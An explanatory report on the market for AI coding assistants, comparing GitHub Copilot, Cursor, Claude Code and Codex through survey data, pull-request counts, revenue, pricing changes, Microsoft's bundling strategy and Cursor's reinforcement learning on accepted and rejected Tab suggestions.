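# Can a large AI company quickly build a competitive coding assistant, and what makes a lead in developer tools last?

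## What a coding assistant consists of, and how to measure a lead

AI coding assistants help people write software. Some only finish the line a programmer is typing, while others carry out a whole task from an instruction. Copilot, which Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub introduced in 2021, was the first to be widely used. Its main challenger for some time was Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere. (SpaceX bought the editor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, but it appears as Cursor in nearly all the evidence.) Anthropic's Claude Code has since passed both Copilot and Cursor, and OpenAI's Codex is gaining users. Google offers several assistants, including Antigravity and Jules.

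Coding assistants have replaced one another in the lead so often in about five years that it is unclear how fast a large company can catch a specialised product, or what keeps a leading product ahead. Business writers use the word "moat" for anything that stops a capable, well-funded rival from taking a firm's customers. Whether coding assistants have a moat depends on what they consist of and which parts a rival can buy, copy or train for itself.

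### One bug fix, from request to merged change

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice when they press the payment button a second time. A developer describes the fault in a sentence to a coding agent, an assistant that carries out whole tasks. The agent then works in a loop, which *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes in four steps. First, the software around the AI model sends it the task. Second, the software checks whether the model's reply contains a tool request, such as a search through the project's files, or a statement that the work is complete. Third, if there is a tool request, the software runs the tool, asking the developer's permission first if the action is sensitive. Fourth, it adds the result to the running record and sends the record back to the model. The loop repeats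 until the model's reply indicates that the task is done.

For the shop, the agent might search for the word "payment", read two files, edit one of them so that a second press has no effect, and write a test. The test fails, so the agent reads the error message, corrects its edit and runs the test again. It then saves the work as a commit, which is a labelled set of edits in the project's history. Next it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Automatic checks run, and a colleague reads the change and merges it.

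The model produces every search, edit and explanation in that sequence. A rival can rent a model or train its own, though few companies can afford to train one at the highest level. Renting is common. JetBrains, a software-tools company, lets users of its coding agent Junie switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). But a company that rents a model cannot stop competitors from renting it too, and it depends on a supplier that may also sell a coding assistant.

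The harness is the software that runs the loop. It lists the tools for the model, detects requests to use them, applies permissions and keeps the record. It is probably the easiest part to copy. Robbes and colleagues describe the loop as conceptually simple, and some of the agents they examined use little more than a command line. One popular agent, OpenCode, is open source, so anyone can read its harness. The fit between harness and model is harder to reproduce. AI laboratories work hard to make their models call tools reliably, and a company that builds both the model and the harness can adjust each to the other.

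Developers type their requests in either a code editor or a terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. A terminal program needs very little interface. A full editor takes much more work to build, but a rival can often plug into an existing one. JetBrains, for example, builds Codex and a version of Anthropic's agent into its editors, and lets dozens of other agents connect through a shared standard.

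Customers control access to their code base, and a rival's tool gains that access as soon as a developer starts it in the project's folder. Teams also write guidance files that tell an agent how their project works, and they can reuse these with other agents fairly easily. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites AGENTS.md, a simple file format that began with Codex and that Jules, Cursor, Copilot and the open-source agent Aider also use.

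Review and testing mostly take place on a code-hosting service, most commonly GitHub. Rivals can connect to GitHub, as Codex, Cursor and Jules do, but copying it is harder because a company's account holds years of project history, permissions and automatic checks.

In a large firm, none of this starts until the security department approves the tool. The department may ask for a SOC 2 report (an outside audit of security practices), sign-on through company accounts, or a version that runs on the firm's own servers. A rival can pay for the audit and build the rest. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index that tracks agents through public data, lists 15 agents with published enterprise profiles. In November, 11 of them held SOC 2 reports, 12 offered company sign-on and account management, and only 5 offered self-hosting.

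### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

The early Copilot had no such loop. The editor sent some of the surrounding code to a model and displayed the suggested continuation, which the developer accepted or ignored. (That OpenAI model was also called Codex, but the current agent is a different product.) In the double-charge example, a completion tool could have finished the corrected line once the developer had found where it belonged, but the developer would still have had to run the tests and propose the change.

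Robbes and colleagues attribute the change to better tool calling and to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. During 2025, all the major AI laboratories, the makers of code editors and a number of start-ups released agents. By the middle of 2026, agents were writing a large part of ordinary commercial code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on the company's Developer Ecosystem Survey of over 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July. Respondents reported that, on average, agents wrote about 47% of their code entirely, while they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges. Only about 22% left more than 80% of their code to agents, so older ways of working persist alongside the new one.

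When the editor chose the model's context, the owner of a good editor had an advantage that a newcomer could not easily match. An agent that searches the project itself needs a terminal and the developer's permission rather than a particular editor.

### What "quickly" and "lasting" mean

A large company can be quick in four different senses, and being quick in one does not guarantee the others.

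Time to release is how long it takes before customers can use the product. For a company that already has a model, this can be short because the harness is simple. Time to comparable performance runs until the product does the same jobs about as well as the leader's, judged by tests on realistic repairs or by developers who have tried both. Time to comparable use runs until a similar share of developers rely on it. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025, and by January 6% of developers were using it at work, which was a fast start. The share was still 6% in mid-2026, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

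Time to profit is the hardest measure for outsiders to determine, because large companies rarely publish the costs of a single product. It also matters less to a company with a profitable cloud or office-software business, which can fund a loss-making assistant for years. A start-up can do so only if investors keep paying.

A lead is durable if it survives three events: a rival gets an equally good model, a rival cuts its price, and the form of the product changes. If customers leave as soon as a rival's model is as good, the leader had little advantage beyond its model. If they leave when a rival halves its price, or adds an assistant to a subscription they already pay for, they saw the products as near substitutes. The shift from completion to agents is the clearest example so far of a change in form, and a company with an excellent completion product can still be late to agents. These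 events seldom happen separately. A new agent often arrives with a better model and a promotional price, so it is difficult to tell which of the three made customers switch.

Distribution, one of several things that might help a product last, is existing access to customers through software they have installed, accounts they hold or contracts their purchasing departments have signed. It is most obviously useful in a price war, because a firm that has it can bundle the product with others it sells. JetBrains found that in January 2026 Copilot's share was 40% in companies with over 5,000 employees, against 29% among all developers. We would expect this gap if Microsoft's contracts with large companies helped Copilot, but large companies may also differ in other ways.

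Usage data are records of what users asked for, accepted, changed or rejected. If the shop's developer rejects the agent's first repair and accepts the second, the assistant's maker can train on that pair of decisions where the customer's contract allows. A newcomer has no such records until it has users. Usage data help mostly by improving the model, so they may delay a rival in catching up, but they do little to keep customers once the rival's model is as good.

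Workflow integration means connecting a tool to the systems a team uses to store, review, test and release code. It tends to raise switching costs, which are the money, time and risk of moving to another product. A freelancer who types requests into a terminal might change tools in an afternoon, whereas a bank might have to repeat a security review and rewrite the automated checks that call the old tool.

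Multi-homing, the use of several competing products at once, works against all of this. A developer who has two agents installed can move work from one to the other without deciding to switch.

### Who uses what

The same JetBrains survey gives the fullest picture of use. JetBrains ran it in eight languages and set a quota of responses for each region in proportion to its own estimate of how many developers work there. It then reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products, so that answers from over-represented groups count for less. The adjustment for familiarity matters because people who know JetBrains are presumably more likely to fill in its questionnaires.

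The table sets the results beside those of JetBrains' January survey. A dash means that JetBrains gave no figure.

| Product | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 | Had heard of it, January 2026 | Had heard of it, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% | 57% | – |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 29% | 21% | 76% | 79% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
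| Cursor (Anysphere, later SpaceX) | 18% | 12% | 69% | 75% |
| JetBrains AI Assistant and/or Junie | 11% | 9% | – | – |
| OpenCode (open source) | – | 7% | – | 42% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 6% | 6% | 29% | 47% |

Copilot had also stood at 29% a year before the mid-2026 survey, so its share seems to have been flat before it fell. Claude Code was the most used tool for 31% of all developers, or about four in five of those who used it at work. The mid-2026 shares in the table add up to 110%, so some respondents must use more than one product. Usage also differs widely by region. In the United States 47% used Claude Code, and in India 15% used Antigravity.

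In a random sample of 15,000, chance alone would shift these percentages by less than one point. A more serious problem is that the two columns come from different surveys. The January figures are from AI Pulse, a smaller JetBrains study of over 10,000 developers. JetBrains promoted it mainly through Instagram ads (and in China through the platform Zhihu) and weighted the results by region, coding experience and familiarity with its products. The difference in method could plausibly account for a point or two, but not for Claude Code's doubling or Codex's fivefold rise. Cursor's six-point loss is somewhat less certain, though JetBrains recorded a much steeper fall in China, from 28% to 16%.

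JetBrains is also a competitor. It sells AI Assistant and Junie, as well as editors in which other companies' agents run. Its own agents had 9% in the survey, down slightly, which is some reassurance about the numbers. Its commentary needs more caution. In April JetBrains concluded from Claude Code's rise that product excellence "now outweighs ecosystem lock-in", then presented its own tools as an open platform for everyone's agents. The rise is real, but a temporary advantage in the underlying model could also explain the figures.

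Claude Code also leads in a newer survey, but its relative lead over Copilot is smaller. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published its annual *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) on 6 October 2026. The survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, although only about 14,400 people answered the question on attitudes to AI. The accompanying post, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), gives 66% for Claude Code and 59% for Copilot, but does not specify which group these percentages cover. It is most likely people who use coding agents, in which case neither figure is comparable with JetBrains' shares of all developers. The ratio between the products is a fairer comparison, and it is nearly two to one in JetBrains' data and close to even in Stack Overflow's.

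Who answers the surveys may be part of the explanation. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents, found mainly through its own website, blog and email list, are not a random sample. Sample and wording can greatly affect the results even on simple questions. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 40% of developers in a smaller poll in April 2026 said they used AI agents at work every day. JetBrains' figure for daily use, one to three months later, was 68%.

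### Why other measures give other rankings

Surveys count people, so someone who uses a product twice a month may count as much as someone who runs it all day. The main alternatives are to count pieces of work, installations or money.

Counting the work agents do relies on the marks they leave in public projects. An agent may name itself as co-author of a commit or submit work from its own account. Claude Code is far ahead on this measure. Amplifying attributed about 1.6 million public GitHub pull requests to it in the week of 26 October 2026, compared with 318,000 to Codex, 119,000 to Cursor and 12,025 to Copilot's agent. JetBrains found nearly twice as many people using Copilot as Cursor, yet Cursor had about ten times as many marked pull requests as Copilot's agent.

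The reversal is weak evidence of how much work the two products do. Microsoft sells Copilot largely to companies whose code is private, and no public count includes that code. Work done inside an editor, or by Codex from the command line, usually enters the project's history under the developer's own name. Some projects also squash a series of commits into one when merging, which can remove the marks. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) warns that absence from such counts does not mean low usage.

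Even among visible work, the ranking of coding assistants can depend on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace left by agents. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for its dedicated account, a common method, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. They also compared their results with a separate count of pull requests, which captured almost entirely different agents. Codex was the largest by pull requests but nearly absent from commits. Counting only pull requests missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits.

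Changes over time are no more reliable, because the marks themselves change. Cursor signed almost none of its commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month through the spring, so its visible output rose sharply over roughly the period in which JetBrains found Cursor's share of developers falling. In the Amplifying index for December, the weekly count for Copilot's agent drops from 12,025 pull requests to 170 within four weeks, and the count for Google's Jules drops from 23,134 to 9. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real, on the ground that the counts are exact, but still describes Jules as rising. A broken detection signal seems much more likely than users abandoning two unrelated products in the same month, particularly since a broken signal caused the index to miss Codex for a time in November 2025.

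Download counts have a similar weakness. Amplifying reported that in June 2026 Codex had 10.9 million weekly downloads from npm, a public store of software packages, and Claude Code had 8.2 million. But by then Anthropic recommended a separate installer, whose downloads npm does not count. Downloads can also outnumber users, since a company's test servers may download the same package many times a day.

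Measuring by revenue gives the most weight to the customers who spend the most and leaves out free users. Revenue also has little connection with visible output. Amplifying divided each product's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by its marked commits and pull requests, and got about $14 for Claude Code, $276 for Cursor and $1,205 for Devin, an agent whose maker, Cognition, sells mainly to large companies. Cursor's run rate was roughly $4 billion, which is high for a product that 12% of developers use. Copilot has 4.7 million paying users but is missing from the comparison because Microsoft does not publish Copilot's revenue.

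## GitHub Copilot: the first leader, with the widest distribution

GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018, released Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) described a tool that suggested whole lines or entire functions while a developer typed. OpenAI supplied the model, which it had trained on a large amount of public source code. Copilot ran inside Visual Studio Code (Gershgorn, *GitHub and OpenAI launch a new AI tool*, 2021), Microsoft's free editor, which 71% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2021 survey used. GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, at $10 a month for individuals, and added a business plan at $19 per user that December. Both prices had not changed by 2026, although what subscribers get has changed a great deal.

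Microsoft therefore started with a strong model, a popular editor and existing contracts with many large companies. According to dev.ua's *GitHub Copilot surpasses 20 million users*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2024 that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it. Developers had few serious alternatives. In *Deepdive* (2026), Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, recalls that eighteen months earlier the simple answer for a company choosing AI tools was a Copilot licence and ChatGPT. Respondents to the newsletter's 2024 survey mentioned those two more often than all other tools combined.

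Copilot was the clear leader in the 2025 survey by Jellyfish, a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, at 42%, but fell to third a year later (Jellyfish, 2026). Claude Code, which had not been an answer option in 2025, came first. Companies could adopt it without dropping Copilot. In the 2025 survey, 48% of companies were already using two or more AI coding tools, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Swamps Gemini Code Assist Amazon Q Among Engineers* (2025).

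### Late, worse or both

Copilot's decline followed the shift from completion to agents. The release dates only partly support the explanation that Copilot declined because GitHub was late with an agent.

| Type of agent | Copilot | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Works inside the editor | Preview February 2025, all Visual Studio Code users from April 2025 | Cursor and Windsurf (another AI editor), November 2024 |
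| Works in the terminal | Preview September 2025 | Claude Code, preview February 2025; Codex, April 2025 |
| Works on a remote server and opens a pull request | Preview May 2025 | Devin, on general sale December 2024; Codex, preview May 2025 |

GitHub previewed its editor agent about ten weeks after Cursor released one, and most users waited another two months to get it. Its remote agent followed OpenAI's by three days. GitHub was clearly late only in the terminal, where it was seven months behind and where Claude Code became popular. It had also tried to handle longer tasks earlier. In April 2024, before Cursor had an agent, GitHub previewed Copilot Workspace, which turned a written request into a plan and then into a set of edits, but it withdrew Workspace a year later.

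GitHub's lateness doesn't fully explain Copilot's decline, because most of the decline came after Copilot began offering all three types of agent in September 2025. In JetBrains' surveys, Copilot's share stayed at 29% until January 2026, then fell to 21% over the following months.

This points to quality, and so do developers' reports about their tools. For *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), Orosz asked newsletter subscribers which AI tools they most love using. Claude Code got mentions from 46%, Cursor from 19% and Copilot from 9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Copilot, because people tend to like tools they chose themselves. Many people use Copilot because their employer decided on it, while Claude Code users have more often picked it themselves.

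Microsoft's encouragement of its own staff to use a competing product is harder to explain away, since they can use Copilot freely. The Verge reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was encouraging thousands of employees, including some who were not developers, to use Claude Code, and that it expected software engineers to use both products and compare them. Thousands of people is more than Microsoft would need to test a competitor's product and learn from it. It seems likely that Copilot was, for a time, both somewhat late and somewhat worse, and that its quality mattered more than its lateness.

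### Why distribution should have been enough

There were good reasons to expect Copilot to keep its lead even if a start-up built a somewhat better tool, because Copilot could reach customers more easily. Developers tend to use what they already have, purchasing departments prefer suppliers they have already approved, and a company with many products can add an assistant to the bundle at a low price.

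Owning the editor helped people find Copilot. By mid-2026, 79% of developers in JetBrains' survey had heard of it, but only 21% used it at work. Defaults matter to some people, since about one in eight of Orosz's respondents said they use whatever model is the default at their company. But a developer can install a coding agent with a single command and keep the same editor. Orosz describes a common setup in which Claude Code runs in a terminal on one side of the screen and an editor on the other side shows the changes for review. When that editor is Visual Studio Code, Microsoft has lost a Copilot user who still uses its editor.

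There is better evidence that large buyers prefer an approved supplier. In the same Pragmatic Engineer survey, which had 906 responses, 75% of people at the smallest companies used Claude Code, while Copilot led at the largest. A summary by COR Summit puts Copilot's share at 56% in companies with over 10,000 employees, and Cursor's at 42% in small start-ups. The respondents were newsletter subscribers, mostly in Europe and the United States, with a median of 11 to 15 years' experience, so these percentages do not describe developers in general. With only about 150 people in a size group, chance alone could also shift a result by around eight points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, particularly since JetBrains also found Copilot stronger in large companies.

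Orosz gives two explanations for the advantage. One is that Microsoft is very good at selling to large companies and at bundling Copilot with its other products, in which case the advantage could last for years. The other is that Claude Code, then nine months old, had not yet been approved at more bureaucratic companies, so the advantage should shrink as approvals arrive. In support of the second explanation, Claude Code's use varied with company size in much the same way as the share of respondents who said they often experiment with tools.

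Google's results complicate the approval explanation. Antigravity was even newer than Claude Code, but its use was around 10% in workplaces of every size. The same was true of Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI. If newness alone kept a product out of large companies, Antigravity's use should have been lower there. Google's existing contracts with many large companies may have helped. That would support the premise about approved suppliers, but it would also mean that Microsoft shares the advantage with other platform companies.

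A company that approves a tool may still replace it. A travel business with 800 engineers in Orosz's article on tool choice rolled out Copilot last year and was already evaluating Claude Code as a replacement, though it remained cautious about cost and depending on one vendor. Some engineers do not wait for their company to decide. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes a warning that engineers go around approved tools "to find something better".

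### The price of a bundle

Copilot's low price helped it keep some customers. At another company in Orosz's article, senior executives were uncomfortable with moving from Copilot, at $40 a month per engineer, to Cursor, at about $65. Claude's team plan cost about $150. For a company with 800 engineers, switching from Copilot to Claude at those prices would add roughly $1.06 million a year. A rival has to be visibly better to justify that expense, and an engineer who prefers it may find the benefit hard to prove to a finance department.

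But Microsoft could not keep the price of agents low the way it can with ordinary software. Bundling usually works because another copy of a program costs its maker almost nothing. A completion tool comes close to this, since each suggestion takes one short call to a model. An agent calls the model at every step of its loop, so the cost rises with use, and a flat subscription attracts the heaviest users.

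In April 2026, GitHub paused new sign-ups to its paid individual plans and tightened usage limits. It said that long sessions, often several at once, now regularly used far more computing resources than the plans could support. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups* cites a vice-president, Joe Binder, who wrote that a few requests now often cost GitHub more than the customer paid for the whole month. The company also paused self-service purchases of the business plan. GitHub had unusually wide distribution, but it was turning customers away because each additional one could lose it money.

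GitHub responded with usage-based billing. Customers previously had an allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost the same as an autonomous session of several hours. Since 1 June, GitHub has charged for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces, at the published rate for each model (GitHub, 2026). Subscription prices did not change, but each subscription now includes credits equal to its price, so a $19 business seat comes with $19 of credits a month. A company can pool credits across its staff, buy more, or set a spending cap. To ease the change, GitHub gave existing business customers $30 of credits per seat from June to August.

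Every Copilot plan still includes completions, which use no credits. GitHub bundles the feature that costs little to run and charges by use for agents, where its rivals are strongest. Paying customers still have a reason to keep Copilot, but less reason to use it for agent work, particularly if a rival that owns its model charges less than the published rate.

### Envelopment, and the comparison with Slack

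*Platform Envelopment* (2011), by Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne, makes a more careful version of the distribution argument. An entrant normally needs a dramatically better product to displace a platform that customers find hard to leave, or value because other people use it. The paper argues that a company from a neighbouring market can instead add the platform's function to its own bundle and sell it to the users they already share. This works best when the two groups of users overlap heavily, and when making or selling the products together saves money.

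Copilot seems to meet both conditions, since nearly everyone who wants a coding assistant also needs an editor and somewhere to store code. But Copilot came first, so Microsoft had no rival to envelop in 2021. Its later response to Cursor fits the theory better. In late 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft added multi-file editing, a free plan and then an agent to Visual Studio Code. Cursor had none of the network effects that make envelopment necessary, so it should have been an easier target than the platforms in the theory. It kept growing anyway, probably because envelopment also requires customers to consider the bundled function good enough.

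Microsoft Teams is the usual example of a later product overtaking the leader through distribution. Slack had about three years' head start in workplace chat when Microsoft released Teams in March 2017 and included it in its office subscriptions at no extra charge. By July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users and had overtaken Slack, which complained to the European Commission a year later and then sold itself to Salesforce. Copilot's position is weaker for two reasons. First, colleagues have to use the same chat service to talk to each other, so a company picks one and individuals cannot easily leave, whereas developers on the same project can each use a different assistant because all of them produce ordinary code. Second, an additional Teams user costs Microsoft very little, while an additional heavy user of agents can cost more than the subscription brings in.

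### The extension marketplace

Microsoft also has control over rival editors through extensions, which developers depend on. These are add-ons that, for example, support a programming language or connect to a remote machine. Most of Visual Studio Code is open source, which is how Anysphere was able to build Cursor from it. But Microsoft runs the main extension marketplace, and its terms allow extensions from it to be used only with Microsoft's own products. Other editors rely on Open VSX, a separate collection that the non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs. Some of Microsoft's own extensions also carry licences that forbid using them with other companies' products.

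For years Microsoft did little to enforce these licences. In April 2025 Cursor users found that Microsoft's extension for C and C++ had stopped working, because a new version checked which editor it was running in. Anysphere said it would switch to open-source alternatives and include them in Cursor.

The restriction made Cursor more expensive to maintain and less convenient for some programmers, but there is little sign that it changed the market. The following January, 18% of developers still used Cursor. Claude Code and Codex don't need the marketplace when they run in a terminal, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offer Visual Studio Code extensions through it. Microsoft's rule therefore hurt Cursor, which had copied Microsoft's editor, but had little effect on the competitor that overtook Copilot.

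### Many suppliers, and models of its own

At its launch, Copilot had a model that few others could offer. This advantage shrank as OpenAI sold its models to everyone and other laboratories caught up. In October 2024, GitHub began to let Copilot users choose models from Anthropic and Google. This protected Copilot against backing the wrong supplier, but much of what customers valued then came from companies building their own assistants. Those companies' models are also expensive. In *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (2026), the developer Simon Willison noted that GitHub had limited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to its $39 individual plan and dropped the earlier Opus models entirely.

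Microsoft now trains coding models itself, mainly to lower this cost. On its July 2026 results call, Microsoft (2026) reported that millions of developers had used one of them, MAI-Code-1-Flash, in Copilot. It also said that developers accepted more of the model's code and that median token use was 10% lower, but it did not specify the baseline. Nadella described a design that keeps the harness, memory and context separate from any one model, so that Microsoft can replace any model whose price rises or that becomes unavailable.

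In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from October, Nadella says the company wants its own models to be as good as each new leading model three to six months after it comes out, while spending far less on training. Microsoft also announced the general release of Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work between several models. Microsoft says it matches the quality of the best models while working up to 40% faster and costing up to 77% less. Nadella argued that customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for every task.

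This is a reasonable strategy for a company with wide distribution and no leading coding model, because much everyday programming does not need the best model and a buyer with several suppliers can bargain. But a lag of three to six months is long in this market, where Claude Code's share doubled in about that time. Copilot's harness also has to work with every model, so it may fit each of them less closely. Microsoft's approach looks strong if the leading models become hard to tell apart on ordinary tasks, but if they keep pulling ahead on difficult ones, Copilot will continue to depend on its competitors for its best results.

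### Fewer developers, more revenue

Microsoft's accounts provide the strongest evidence that Copilot is doing well. In July 2026 the company reported 50 million Copilot users, continued growth in business seats, and Copilot revenue up more than 60% from the previous quarter.

The number of users is the least informative of these figures, and Microsoft did not define it. When the company reported 20 million users in 2025, a GitHub spokesperson told TechCrunch that this meant "all-time users", according to Slashdot's *5 Million People Tried Microsoft's AI Coding Tool 'GitHub Copilot'*. That count included everyone who had tried Copilot once and never returned, so it could only rise. It had passed 26 million by October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's results, and the 50 million is probably a continuation of the same count.

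Two other numbers better indicate active use. SQ Magazine dates the figure of 4.7 million paid subscribers to Microsoft's call of 28 January 2026 and reports growth of about 75% over the year. In October, Microsoft reported that 3 million people had used its own coding model in Copilot during the previous month. Copilot's total number of monthly users must be at least that high, and presumably much higher, because many people use Copilot only with other models.

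The revenue figure is more impressive, especially since usage-based billing applied only to June, the last month of the quarter. If monthly revenue in April and May had stayed at the previous quarter's average, June revenue would have had to be about 2.8 times that average to raise the quarter's total by 60%. Revenue probably grew somewhat in April and May, so the actual jump in June was smaller, but a large part of the increase must have come with the new billing. New individual customers are unlikely to explain it, because GitHub had closed sign-ups for individual plans in April.

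Microsoft reported in October that credit consumption by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since the change in billing. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the business cloud division that includes GitHub Copilot had beaten expectations because of stronger adoption and use of the product. The company gave no new number of Copilot users, as Millward notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), and discussed revenue and usage instead.

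This is consistent with the surveys, because revenue also depends on how much each user spends. If 29 of a company's 100 developers use Copilot at $19 a month, the company pays $551 a month. If only 21 use it later, but they run agents and spend an average of $42 each, the company pays $882, or 60% more, even though more than a quarter of the users have left. Companies also often pay for seats that nobody uses, which add revenue but don't show up when a survey asks what people use at work. The market is also growing, so a smaller share can still mean more customers.

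Revenue also rose partly because costs shifted to customers. GitHub acknowledged that it had absorbed much of the rising expense of running models for them. Once customers began to pay for the same work, revenue rose without any increase in demand. Hood reported in July that growing Copilot use had reduced profit margins in Microsoft's cloud division and that margins improved after the June change. But Microsoft does not publish Copilot's profit, and when a customer runs Claude through Copilot, some of the money presumably goes to Anthropic. Microsoft also has a stake in Anthropic, on which it recorded a gain of $3.2 billion in the same quarter.

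## Cursor: a start-up's lead, its usage data and its sale to SpaceX

Cursor won its customers without Microsoft's sales contracts and, at first, without its own model. Four MIT students founded Anysphere, Cursor's maker, in early 2022 and released their first product in March 2023, according to Blockport's *SpaceX gets option to buy AI coding firm Cursor for $60B*. By then GitHub had been charging for Copilot for nine months. Anysphere rebuilt Visual Studio Code around AI features and paid to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs.

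Starting from Microsoft's code saved Anysphere a great deal of work. It also made Cursor easy to try, because developers could keep their settings, keyboard shortcuts and most extensions. An extension can change only the parts of the editor that Microsoft opens to it, but Anysphere could change anything in its own copy, including how it displays suggested edits.

### The features that set Cursor apart

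Cursor's best-known feature, Tab, predicts the developer's next edit. It can continue the text, as the early Copilot did, but it can also change existing lines and suggest where to edit next. If the online shop's developer renames a payment function, Tab can jump to the next line that still uses the old name and offer the correction, so the developer can fix a dozen places by pressing the same key repeatedly.

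Cursor also searches the whole code base by meaning. It splits the project into pieces and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents what the piece is about. When the developer asks where the shop charges cards, Cursor looks for the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It can find the right function even if the function's name contains neither "charge" nor "card", and it can pass code to the model from files the developer has never opened.

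In 2024 Cursor added changes across several files from one instruction. The developer could describe the double-charge fault, then review edits to the payment page, the server code and the tests together. (Cursor first called this feature Composer, a name it later gave to its own models.)

Little direct evidence shows which of these features won users from Copilot. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for the investment-data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) credits Cursor's interface and the freedom to choose any model. The timing suggests that the features alone don't explain Cursor's growth, most of which came after Microsoft had copied multi-file editing by the end of 2024 and GitHub had launched its own prediction of the next edit in February 2025.

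### From $65 million to $2 billion in fifteen months

Every public figure for Cursor's revenue is a run rate, and many are outside estimates. The earliest figures in the table come from *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

| Date | Annual run rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| February 2025 | $100 million | Estimate by Sacra |
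| April 2025 | $200 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| June 2025 | Over $500 million | Company announcement |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Company announcement |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | Press reports |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | Analyst's figure, Granda |

At the start of this series, Sacra put Copilot at $400 million, about six times as much as Cursor. The table is a better guide to the general pace than to exact dates, because companies tend to announce round numbers when they reach them and analysts then repeat the last published number. That may be why the figure did not change between February and April 2026.

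Later estimates of Cursor's revenue differ. In June, *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) put the $60 billion price at 20 to 30 times Cursor's run rate, which implies a run rate of $2 billion to $3 billion. Amplifying's figure is about $4 billion, which would make the price only 15 times revenue. On either estimate, revenue held up or grew while Cursor's share of developers fell. As with Copilot, the remaining customers may have been spending more, particularly since about 60% of Cursor's revenue came from companies in early 2026.

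### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Microsoft could copy Cursor's features within months, so Cursor needed another advantage to stay ahead. Its usage data are the obvious candidate. Tab is the clearest example, because developers respond to each suggestion almost at once, either pressing the Tab key to accept it or carrying on with something else.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (September 2025), describes how the company trains on these responses. Tab runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handled more than 400 million requests a day at the time. It must also decide when to show nothing, because a wrong suggestion interrupts the developer and the code sometimes gives no clue about what the developer will do next.

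Copilot once used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. A programmer who examined the filter in 2022 found that it was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the filter's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid suggestions that developers were likely to reject.

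The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average and is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward will learn to make suggestions only when their predicted chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

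To adjust the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which rests on this equation:

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the developer's code, a is what the model did, and R is the reward that followed. π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that action, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. E is an average over many requests. Each update raises the probability of rewarded actions and lowers that of penalised ones, in proportion to the reward. Cursor can estimate everything on the right-hand side from its records, so it doesn't need to pay people to judge suggestions.

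The average has to cover actions by the model Cursor is currently training. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model and no longer give a correct estimate. Cursor therefore sends each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Having many users helps most here. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor handles 25 million to 33 million in one round. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need about a week to collect as many, so it would have to update less often or learn from a smaller, noisier sample.

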